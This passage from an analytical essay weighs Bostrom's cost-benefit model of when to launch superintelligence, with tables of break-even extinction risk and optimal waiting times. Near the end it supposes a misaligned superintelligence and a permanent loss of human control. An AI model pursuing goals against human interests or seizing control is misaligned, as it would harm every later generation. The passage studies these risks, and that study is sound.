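Finally, they assume a large and stable population. Thorstad cites demographers who project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

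The people alive today have about 330 billion years of life left between them, at 40 years each. This table compares that with the future years that extinction would prevent:

| Assumption about the future | Future life-years | Multiple of the years left to people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 3 million |
| 10 billion people, 1% risk per century | 99 trillion | 300 |
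| 10 billion people, 20% risk per century | 4 trillion | 12 |
| 30 billion more births, 73 years each | 2.2 trillion | 7 |

So Thorstad's corrections greatly weaken the claim that reducing extinction risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else. Future people still matter, though, because even in the last row, they would lose several times as many years of life to extinction as people alive today would.

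Superintelligence might also remove most other dangers, as McAleese argued, and give humanity a very long future. Thorstad largely sets aside the possibility that risk is high now but will soon drop permanently.

That possibility is a reason to hurry even on the impersonal view, because humanity might die out while it waits. Suppose other dangers carry a background extinction risk of 20% per century until a successful launch removes them all, and that the long future afterwards is nearly all that matters. It is then best to launch when the yearly fall in AI risk equals the yearly background risk multiplied by the chance of a successful launch. In the earlier example, where AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this means waiting about 30 years, compared with 9.4 on the person-affecting view. With a background risk of 1% per century, the wait is about 59 years. Both views reject an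 immediate launch in this example.

### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's model gives a failed launch a value of zero, as if everyone died immediately. But people might survive without control over their future, or live on in conditions worse than death. Let V₀ be the QALYs people expect without superintelligence, V₁ the QALYs after a success and F the average value of a failure. The break-even risk is then

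x = (V₁ − V₀) ÷ (V₁ − F).

F is zero for immediate death and negative for a life worse than death. In the invented cases below, suffering lasts as long as the good life would have. Unless stated otherwise, each year of suffering is as bad as a year of life today is good.

| What failure means | Break-even if success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| People live 40 more years, half as well as now | 98.6% | 50% |
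| Everyone dies | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| A 10% chance of lasting suffering, otherwise death | 88.3% | 30.3% |
| Lasting suffering | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| Lasting suffering, ten times as intense | 8.8% | 3.0% |

A small chance of suffering lowers the limit only slightly unless the suffering is extreme. A one-in-ten chance of the last outcome has the same effect as certain ordinary lasting suffering. The risk of suffering also lengthens the best wait. In the 50% example, the wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 16 if failure meant ordinary lasting suffering instead of death.

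Bostrom also considers the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone. In that case the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100%, but only if life under such a system would be at least as good as life without it. Someone who values freedom might consider it worse, even if the system kept people healthy and comfortable. On the impersonal view, a permanent loss of control could be nearly as bad as extinction, because it would affect every later generation.

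Several commenters worried less about misaligned AI than about a small group building a superintelligence that obeys them and using it to dominate everyone else permanently. Others replied that the powerful would have no economic need for servants once machines did everything better, and that most selfish people would share generously if they had to give up almost nothing. But some rulers have enjoyed domination for its own sake, and people without economic or military power could not resist such a ruler. The ruler could also use the medicine that lets people live to 1,400 to keep prisoners alive that long.

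The model would count this outcome as a successful launch, because the AI would have done exactly what its owners wanted. The harm would have to appear as a lower quality of life after the launch. If half of humanity had good lives and the other half had lives equally far below zero, the average quality would be zero and no risk of extinction would be worth taking.
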